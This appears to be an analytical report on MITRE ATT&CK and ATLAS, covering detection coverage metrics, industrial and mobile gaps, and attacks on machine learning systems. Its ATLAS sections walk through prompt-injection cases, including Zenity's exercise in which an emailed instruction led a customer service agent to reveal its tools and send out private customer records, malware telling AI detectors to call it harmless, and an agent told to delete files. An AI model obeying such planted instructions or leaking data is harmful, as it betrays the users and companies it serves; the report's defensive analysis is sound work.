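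Industries use different names for devices that do much the same job, which makes it hard to map incidents consistently. Industrial Cyber reports that in October 2025 MITRE added a field for related assets, which links an industry's own terms to the general entry. The same release added distributed control system controllers, which run large continuous processes. A year later, MITRE also attached assets to its detection guidance.

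An asset entry describes a type of device, not a specific model. The Triconex controllers in Saudi Arabia and the Rockwell controller in MITRE's laboratory did the same job, so both fit the same entry for safety controllers. But a defender could read the messages sent to one far more easily than those sent to the other. The entry would show this difference if it had a field for which protocols a device uses and whether a public tool can read them.

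### From advice to analytics

The other repair concerns detection. For years, each technique came with a passage of advice and a list of data sources. In October 2025, MITRE replaced the passages with *detection strategies* and retired the data sources. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) explains that a strategy sets out the general approach, while its *analytics* give the logic for a particular platform. Beard's *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update* (2025) quotes Lex Crumpton, who leads ATT&CK's work on defence, as calling the change "a complete restructuring". The aim is to let defenders connect one event with others in a possible chain. For example, MITRE's advice on System Firmware links a controller's restart to the large transfer before it.

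ICS gained most from this in 2026, when its analytics rose from 96 to 302. It now has about three for each technique or sub-technique, up from one in April, compared with 2.5 in Enterprise and 1.7 in Mobile. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces guidance of this kind for ICS, such as watching for a machine that suddenly connects to many devices, or for devices that start using discovery functions they have never used before.

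These instructions give a plant's staff a place to begin, and some of them work without a full understanding of the protocol. For example, staff can detect that a workstation is contacting 40 controllers without reading the messages. Other instructions depend on the content of the messages, so the obstacle that Hahn and colleagues describe still applies to them. The number of analytics shows how much guidance MITRE has written, but nobody has yet repeated the 2021 test to measure how much more a plant can detect with that guidance.

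### What a phone hides

A company can give security software on a Windows computer deep enough permissions to record every program as it starts. A security app on a phone can't do this, because Android and iOS isolate apps from one another. MITRE didn't begin writing detection strategies for Mobile until April 2026, and had to revise them six months later to account for this limit.

MITRE's list of data for Mobile includes process creation and command execution, as well as the app permissions and settings that most employers can check. An employer that fully manages its Android phones can collect some of the process and command records. On an employee's own iPhone, it may get little more than a few settings and a list of the apps the employer installed.

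When defenders can't detect a technique on an office network, their employer can usually buy or configure a sensor to fill the gap. On phones, often only Apple, Google or the phone company could supply the missing data, so the employer may have to rely on prevention. If a coverage chart marks both gaps in red, someone may look for a phone monitoring product that can't exist.

### Why the share of techniques covered misleads

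Security teams often colour the matrix green where they have a detection and red where they don't, then report the green share. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) uses the Windows scheduler to show what is wrong with this. An attacker can create a scheduled task with a command, with PowerShell, from a task definition file or by editing the Windows registry directly. Feffer calls each of these an *implementation*, meaning a way of carrying out the technique that leaves its own traces. A team that can detect two of eight known implementations colours the whole technique green, even though its coverage is only 2/8.

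A coverage chart can greatly overstate what a team can detect. If ten techniques have eight implementations each, and the team has one rule per technique that detects only one implementation, the chart shows 100% coverage even though the team can detect only ten of the 80 implementations.

Defenders may still be vulnerable to an implementation they can detect. Feffer judges the signal behind a detection by its *robustness*, or how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, and its *precision*, or how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for the name of a known malicious task is precise, but the attacker can change the name in seconds. A rule that reports every new task is much harder to avoid, but it will also report every software update.

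The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has applied these measures to 144 detection rules that use Windows security logs and are written in Sigma, an open format that many security teams share. In its summary of the case study, the Center concludes that the ATT&CK labels on the rules did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. The follow-up study tested the rules against the behaviour of Volt Typhoon. High coverage of the group's techniques masked gaps in which implementations the rules covered and in how robust and precise the rules were. Volt Typhoon is a revealing test because it relies heavily on tools already on the victim's system, so precise signals are scarce.

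Detection rules may also be faulty. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports research in which 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing. Attackers can also stop them from working. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* describes a case in which the ransomware group CACTUS disabled two security products. Investigators could still make progress because one site had also kept thorough Windows audit logs. A chart that counted only techniques would not have shown the benefit of that second source.

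Charts of preventive measures have the same weakness. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) links more than 200 cloud security controls to ATT&CK in over 900 mappings. One control, automated security testing of applications, can help against up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques, so a company that runs a single superficial test could claim to cover all 20.

### Beyond Windows

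In every domain, labeling a rule with a technique is no evidence that the rule will catch that technique. The 2021 evaluation had already suggested this for industrial systems, where Microsoft's product recorded 96 substeps but put only 33 in context. Much of the Windows work also applies directly inside plants, because Triton's operators, like most attackers who reach controllers, worked from a Windows machine.

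The scores don't transfer to ICS. Feffer's team compiled its list of implementations from ATT&CK's procedure examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small test attacks, and matched them with fields in Windows logs. That works for the Windows scheduler because it has many procedure examples. But few attacks on industrial equipment are known, so an ICS technique may have only one recorded implementation. A plant that detects it would score a perfect 1/1, mostly because so little is known about the alternatives. For ICS, the number of known implementations should appear beside the fraction, and engineers who know the equipment should add implementations that attackers haven't yet used.

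The balance between robustness and precision also changes. An attacker who replaces a controller's program over the network has to send it the new one, so that signal is hard to avoid. But engineers do the same thing during maintenance, so the signal is not precise. In the cloud, creating an account through a web page and creating one with a script both use the provider's management interface and often leave much the same record. Counting implementations there reveals less than checking whether the company has switched the logs on, keeps them long enough and can tell a real administrator from an impostor.

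## Applying the method to machine learning systems

A machine learning model learns patterns from examples and applies them to new cases, for instance to recognise a face or answer a question. Attackers can tamper with the examples, look for inputs the model gets wrong, or query it enough times to build a copy. Some of these attacks don't require breaking into a system, because anyone can use the model.

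In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an ATT&CK-style table of attacks on machine learning systems. Eleven other organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Microsoft wanted security analysts to use the matrix for red teaming, by running similar attacks on their own companies' models and checking whether their monitoring detected them.

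MITRE relaunched it in June 2021 as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. The table shows its growth. The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), the September 2025 figures from MITRE's update notes, the November 2025 figures from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the July 2026 figures from the catalogue's own data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
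|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | About 60 |

The last figure is approximate. MITRE numbers its case studies from zero and had reached at least 59, but it may have removed some.

ATLAS grew from 30 techniques to 66 in four years, then gained 35 more in ten months. Much of the recent growth concerns large language models, which generate text, and *agents*, which use these models to carry out tasks with other software. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says its project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so these counts will soon be out of date.

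### Why ATLAS is outside ATT&CK

Machine learning would meet most of the criteria for an ATT&CK domain. The attacks take place in computer systems, and attackers face constraints that Enterprise doesn't describe, such as having to influence a model they can only query. But in 2020 the field lacked the evidence of real attacks needed to use the ATT&CK name.

Only one of the seven early ATLAS case studies numbered 6 to 12, which all date from October 2020, involved hostile users. MITRE labels five of them as exercises. In another, security researchers got into the source code of the facial recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server. In the remaining one, hostile users coordinated to send abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Tay began to produce similar abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its launch in 2016.

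This shortage is the most likely reason for a separate catalogue, but it has eased. Of the 54 case studies numbered 5 to 58, MITRE labels 16 as incidents. The ICS matrix started with a small number of well-documented attacks, so MITRE could probably justify a small machine learning domain today. But that domain would have to leave out most of the techniques that only researchers have used, which make up a large part of ATLAS.

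### Fourteen borrowed tactics

ATLAS launched with all 14 tactics that Enterprise then had, plus two of its own. Creation dates in the current data suggest that MITRE later dropped four of the 14 and then restored them, much as it restored Privilege Escalation to ICS. Of these four, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access date from October 2023, Command and Control from April 2024, and Lateral Movement from October 2025. The other ten date from January 2022, when MITRE seems to have rewritten them for AI systems.

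Some of the rewritten definitions are too narrow for the techniques under them. MITRE defines Defense Evasion in ATLAS as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. This definition covers malware disguised to fool a model that screens files, but the column also includes *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a language model to ignore its safety rules.

Execution has a similar problem. MITRE defines it as running malicious code hidden in AI files or software, but lists *prompt injection* under it. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. This need not involve any code. MITRE could widen the definition, as it did in ATT&CK for ICS.

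Borrowed tactics also have to be updated when ATT&CK changes. MITRE split Enterprise's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, but three months later ATLAS still had the old tactic, linked to an identifier that now belongs to Stealth. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a catalogue of financial fraud published in April 2026, reduces this work by using ATT&CK's own techniques where they exist and adding new ones only where they don't.

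### Access to a model, and preparing to attack it

MITRE invented two tactics for ATLAS, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

**AI Model Access** covers gaining "some level of access to an AI model". An attacker might have a complete copy of the model, send it requests over the internet, use a product that contains it, or stand in view of a camera that feeds it. This tactic has the same weakness as the withdrawn mobile tactics, because most of these describe the attacker's position rather than something the attacker has achieved. For example, anyone with a browser can question a public chatbot.

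MITRE has a better justification this time, because an attacker's level of access largely determines which attacks are possible. Someone with a copy of the model can test attacks in private as often as they like, while the owner can count and limit requests from someone who can only query it. Access to a secret model may also be a real goal, like access to a password. Still, a label on each case study could record the attacker's position, as one did for mobile techniques.

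**AI Attack Staging** covers tailoring an attack to a particular model. The attacker may build a *proxy model*, a stand-in for practicing the attack, or craft inputs to mislead the target. Staging is a preparatory goal, similar to Resource Development, which covers acquiring tools and accounts, but staging depends on what the attacker knows about the target. One technique, altering the target model itself, is listed under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence, so a single action can be counted twice.

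MITRE acknowledges that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent. F3 is stricter and includes a technique only if an institution can see its effects during the fraud, so a rehearsal on the attacker's own computer would not qualify. Red teams can still learn from such techniques, but defenders who use the ATLAS matrix to track their coverage should expect some lasting gaps in this column.

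### A fraud with wigs and forged licences

Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California. He had collected real people's identities and obtained fake driving licences that combined their details with photographs of himself in wigs. ID.me, a company that checks identities online, compared each licence photograph with a selfie of him in the same wig. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison.

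In ATLAS, an analyst could put the stolen identities, fake licences and new accounts under Resource Development. The man reached the face-matching model through an ordinary product, which counts as AI Model Access. Getting past the check falls under Evade AI Model, a technique that MITRE lists under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Initial Access seems the best fit, since passing the check got him into the system. ATLAS has no tactic for his withdrawals from cash machines, whereas F3 has one called Monetization.

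Evade AI Model fits this case only loosely. The licence and the selfie showed the same man, so the model apparently matched them correctly. The check failed because ID.me accepted forged licences. A defender who read only the technique's name might buy a better face-matching model when better forgery detection was more urgent.

Attacks on identity checks caused some of the clearest harm documented in ATLAS. MITRE's fact sheet cites a case in which an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority caused losses of more than $77 million.

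### A research exercise with an email agent

In June 2025, the AI security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent that it had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read incoming emails, looked up each customer's history and passed each request to a suitable consultant.

Each step has a place in ATLAS:

1. The researchers worked out which inbox an agent was managing (Reconnaissance).
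2. They emailed instructions that the agent followed (prompt injection, under Execution).
3. The agent revealed its data sources and tools (Discover AI Agent Configuration, under Discovery).
4. It retrieved private customer records (Data from AI Services, under Collection).
5. It sent them out with its own email tool (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, under Exfiltration).

Microsoft fixed the problem, and the researchers' prompts no longer work, although others might.

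The techniques fit this attack so well partly because Zenity helped to write them. It worked with MITRE on 14 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques for agents, including those in steps 3 to 5. Zenity also built the target and carried out the attack. Microsoft's fix shows that the weakness was real, but the exercise is poor evidence that the same techniques suit agents built by other people.

### Incidents, exercises and maturity

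ATLAS includes both real attacks and what Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* calls "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. MITRE labels each case study as an *incident* or an *exercise*, so readers should be able to tell which kind of evidence they have.

The labels "incident" and "exercise" aren't entirely reliable. The Clearview AI case counts as an incident, although the intruders were researchers. The case of MathGPT, a public website that used a language model to solve maths problems, counts as an exercise, although the attacker obtained the site's real access key and disrupted the service. Readers who want to know whether an attack was hostile can check who carried it out.

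Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique one of three maturity labels. The table compares them with ATT&CK's grades of evidence.

| ATLAS label | Evidence required | Nearest ATT&CK grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in a research or academic setting | Unreported |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | Unreported |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident | Reported, or one of the two grades for private evidence |

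Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS puts all attacks seen in real use into one category and divides those not seen in use into separate categories. It also labels every technique with its category and lets users filter by that label.

A low label doesn't mean that a technique is difficult. MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers for information about a target as only Feasible, but rates searching collections of unpublished papers as Demonstrated, although anyone can do either. The difference presumably reflects which one appears in a documented exercise.

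A technique can count as Realized even if it failed, because the definition requires only that a threat actor used it. For example, in 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype, Skynet, containing a message that instructed AI malware detectors to report the malware as harmless. The message failed on the models that Check Point tested.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use it

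ATT&CK already covered some attackers who use AI as a tool. *T1588.007*, Glexia's copy of the Enterprise sub-technique Artificial Intelligence, describes attackers who obtain language models to help with research, simple scripts and deceptive emails. In October 2026, MITRE added what it calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to Enterprise. It probably added only a few, since Enterprise grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques between April and October.

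ATLAS also includes both kinds of attack, so the two catalogues increasingly overlap. All the cases in this table are in ATLAS, but several would fit at least as well in ATT&CK.

| Case | Role of AI | Best place |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites with altered brand logos, which fooled an image model (2022) | Target | ATLAS |
| ProKYC, a tool that makes fake documents and selfie videos to pass identity checks (2024) | Tool and target | ATLAS |
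| Stolen cloud credentials used to sell access to language models (2024) | Stolen resource | ATT&CK |
| LAMEHUG, malware that has a language model write its commands (2025) | Tool | ATT&CK |
| SesameOp, malware that receives its orders through an OpenAI service (2025) | Communication channel | ATT&CK |

In the last three cases, the attackers used a model or an AI service without needing to corrupt or mislead it. Ukrainian authorities attribute LAMEHUG to APT28, a group already listed in ATT&CK, and an analyst studying APT28 would expect to find the malware in ATT&CK too.

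*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped 13,873 observations to ATT&CK, finding a category for every one. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement.

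Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK lacks entries for what makes the worst attackers dangerous, such as using a model to link the stages of an attack and select the next step on its own. Their main example is an espionage group that turned Claude Code, a programming agent, into a largely autonomous attacker. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

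The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic designed it and one of its three components is the model's contribution to the harm. An attacker who has the model do more of the work will therefore tend to score higher. The finding about technique counts doesn't depend on the score, since the group's attacks on governments and critical infrastructure were plainly serious.

A new technique may be the wrong remedy, though, because ATT&CK had an entry for every observed action, and autonomy concerns who chooses and connects the actions. A field on each campaign page for how much the attackers automated would record autonomy without adding an "action" that accompanies all the others. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

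### Where an attack on a hosted agent belongs

Zenity's customer service agent ran in a cloud service, which ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix covers. Its mailbox and customer records were ordinary company assets, and a company's usual security team would have to deal with the theft. Agents appeal to attackers for the same reason powerful accounts do. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* points out that agents may have access to tools and data that users can't reach directly.

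But the attack worked because the agent treated a customer's email as an instruction, which an ordinary mail program wouldn't do. This suggests testing each step by asking whether it would still work if a conventional program with the same permissions replaced the agent. If it would, the step belongs in ATT&CK, and if it depends on how a model interprets its input, it belongs in ATLAS.

The test has a different result for a 2025 attack on users of Postmark, an email delivery service. An attacker published a package that let agents send email through Postmark, waited until it was popular, and then changed it to send them a copy of every message. Any program that used the package would have leaked the same emails. ATT&CK could therefore describe the attack without ATLAS, which lists it as an incident.

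Recording Zenity's whole attack still requires both ATLAS and ATT&CK, just as recording an attack on a plant's workstation requires both the Enterprise and ICS matrices. MITRE could eventually make agents a platform within Enterprise, which would suit the people who defend them. ESXi is a precedent, but agents would need more new techniques, and there is less evidence to base them on. For example, ATLAS has four case studies of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own devices, and all four are exercises rather than real attacks.

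According to MITRE's *AI Agent*, attackers can use an agent on the victim's own computer for command and control, since it can often run commands and reach the internet. The agent then replaces the malicious program that an attacker would otherwise have to install. ATLAS seems the right place for the method of taking over the agent, and ATT&CK for most of what the attacker does through it.

### Harm without an attacker

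MITRE defines every ATLAS tactic by what an adversary is doing, but models can also fail without one. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. A programmer who follows the advice will usually find nothing to install, and ATLAS doesn't cover that failure. If someone publishes malicious software under the invented name, the same mistake becomes part of an attack, and ATLAS has a case study on this danger. A company that kept only ATLAS-style records wouldn't learn about the fault until someone had exploited it or shown how to.

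Agents make the boundary between attacks and accidents harder to draw because they can act. In July 2025, an attacker slipped instructions into a programming extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, telling an agent to delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the attack. An agent that misunderstood a request to free up space might delete the same files and leave much of the same log, but only the Amazon case belongs in ATLAS because it involved an attacker.

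In the Mexican breach, Claude picked out the industrial server by itself, but analysts can attribute the whole intrusion to the person who directed it to explore the victim's network. When nobody intends any harm, analysts could try treating the agent as the adversary. Existing techniques would describe many of its actions, such as deleting data. The tactics would fit badly, because each describes an attacker's goal, and an agent that has misread an instruction may not have any of those goals. Initial Access and Credential Access would often be empty, since the owner gave the agent its access and passwords. The agent also differs from an adversary such as Sandworm Team because its owner can restrict or replace it.

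A record of failures could drop the requirement for intent. Anthropic's risk score does this by adding its components instead of multiplying them. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool. The score would be zero if the other components were multiplied by an intent of zero, but adding them still shows that something dangerous happened.

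ATLAS recommends limiting how many steps an agent takes, how often it uses its tools and how much it spends. These limits would restrain an agent that malfunctions as well as one that an attacker has hijacked. A company that uses agents should therefore record accidents separately from attacks and link them to ATLAS where the same protections apply.

### Systems that change within months

MITRE can rename an ATLAS entry fairly easily when the technology changes. In September 2025 it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Like the neutral names for cloud platforms, the new name should last longer. MITRE also labels techniques by broad platform, such as Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI.

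Case studies go out of date faster. Four that cover about a week in early 2026 use two names for the same agent, ClawdBot and OpenClaw. Google has fixed the flaw behind an exercise on its chatbot Bard, so the attack no longer works as described. The maturity labels record whether a technique has ever worked, so a technique can remain Demonstrated after every known example has stopped working. MITRE could add the date when someone last confirmed that each attack worked.

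Monthly releases keep ATLAS current but create more work for its users. A security team that reviews its labels twice a year for ATT&CK may have to review them far more often for ATLAS, or work with outdated charts.

### Whether to include demonstrated attacks

Prompt injection is a good test case for whether a catalogue should include attacks known mainly from research. Among case studies 5 to 58, at least 15 of the 38 exercises involve it, but only two of the 16 incidents, Skynet and Amazon Q, involve instructions planted for a model or agent to follow. Neither attempt succeeded.

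These figures support the case against including demonstrated attacks, because they suggest that researchers and real attackers have different priorities. In at least six of the 16 incidents, the intruders did not try to influence a model's behaviour. They used badly configured or exposed servers, malicious packages, stolen credentials, or malware hidden in model files. Even attackers who target models may use simple methods. The phishing sites with altered logos fooled one model, but other parts of the security product caught them. As with firmware attacks in ICS, giving every technique equal attention could distract a small company from its exposed servers.

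Exercises are also a biased sample. Many come from companies that sell protection for AI systems, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked than ones that failed.

The main reason to include exercises as well as real incidents is that exercises can warn readers earlier. In August 2023, a researcher showed that a model shared on Hugging Face, a public repository, could carry malware into a company that used it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models there that unknown attackers had uploaded. A catalogue restricted to real incidents might not have warned its readers until then, 18 months after the researcher's demonstration. Many exercises also involve products that people were using at the time, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Prompt injection may also be underreported, because a malicious instruction can look like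 ordinary text and victims may not notice it.

MITRE is right to include demonstrated attacks in ATLAS, mainly because the maturity labels let readers set them aside. Techniques labelled only Feasible have a weaker claim to inclusion and could go on a separate watch list. A company with one security employee should start with the Realized techniques and secure its servers, passwords and software packages. Before giving an agent access to its mailbox, it should also read about the demonstrated attacks on email agents, while it can still limit what the agent can send.
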